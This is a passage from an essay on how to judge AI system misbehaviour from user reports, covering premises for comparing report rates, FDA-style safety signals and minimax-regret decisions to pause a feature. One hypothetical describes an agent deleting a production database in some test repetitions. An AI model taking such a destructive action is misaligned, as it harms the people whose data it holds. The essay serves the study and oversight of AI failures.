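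Channels can also disagree for a known reason. Anthropic said of an earlier episode that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Going with the majority of channels, or trusting the evaluations because they were more formal, would have given the wrong answer.

### From more reports to worse behaviour

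Inferring worse behaviour from a higher reported rate depends on six premises. The last column applies them to the coding tool and the companion app, using only what an outsider with verified reports would know.

| Premise | Check | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Context a has more reports per use | Remove duplicates and count uses in the same unit and period | Holds |
| The gap is not due to chance | Calculate an interval for the ratio | Holds, at 2.9 to 5.5 |
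| The reports are true by one standard | Have reviewers judge a random sample without knowing the product | Holds |
| Both contexts have the same recording rules | Compare forms, legal duties and the dates of any changes | Holds |
| Reporting differs by less than the gap | Audit a random sample of uses, or compare the tipping point with outside evidence | Unsupported |
| Users give the system comparable tasks | Run both versions on the same tasks | Unknown |

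The first five premises together support the claim that misbehaviour is more common in context a. The sixth is needed only to claim that the system itself is also worse there, since harder tasks may make a coding tool fail more often.

People can easily overlook the fifth premise because nothing in the reports contradicts it. The FDA's guidance recommends calculating reporting rates, but warns that they can "by no means be considered incidence rates", even for comparisons. That warning may be too strict when a gap is far larger than any plausible difference in reporting, but such gaps are uncommon.

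A developer can sometimes find the fault behind the reports without estimating differences in who reports. Anthropic did not need to know how readily Claude Code users complain, because it could identify the changes that had caused the problems.

### Acting on a single report

Investigators do not need to compare rates before they start, which matters because these checks take time and people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. According to the FDA, even one well-documented case can be a safety signal, particularly if the event is extremely rare without the drug or if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. A signal calls for investigation, which may or may not find that the drug was responsible.

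If a user reports that an agent deleted a production database, the developer can check the logs and repeat the task in a closed environment. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 3 of 20 repetitions. The behaviour is real and the developer should fix it, but the developer chose this task because it had gone wrong, so 15% is not an estimate of the true rate. The case also doesn't show that the agent is worse than a competitor whose users have reported nothing.

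A company can also take stronger measures before anyone knows the rate. Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose that pausing a feature costs $1 million, and that leaving it running costs $10 million if the fault is serious and nothing if it is not. The company's maximum regret is $1 million if it pauses and $9 million if it does not, so under this rule it should pause. Because the rule ignores how likely the fault is, it could justify a pause over any imaginable disaster. A verified report therefore matters because it shows that the failure can happen.

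Even if developers investigate every severe report, a bias remains, because they will examine the products whose users complain and may never look at the others. A company that also investigates contexts with few reports is more likely to find harm that users there do not recognise.
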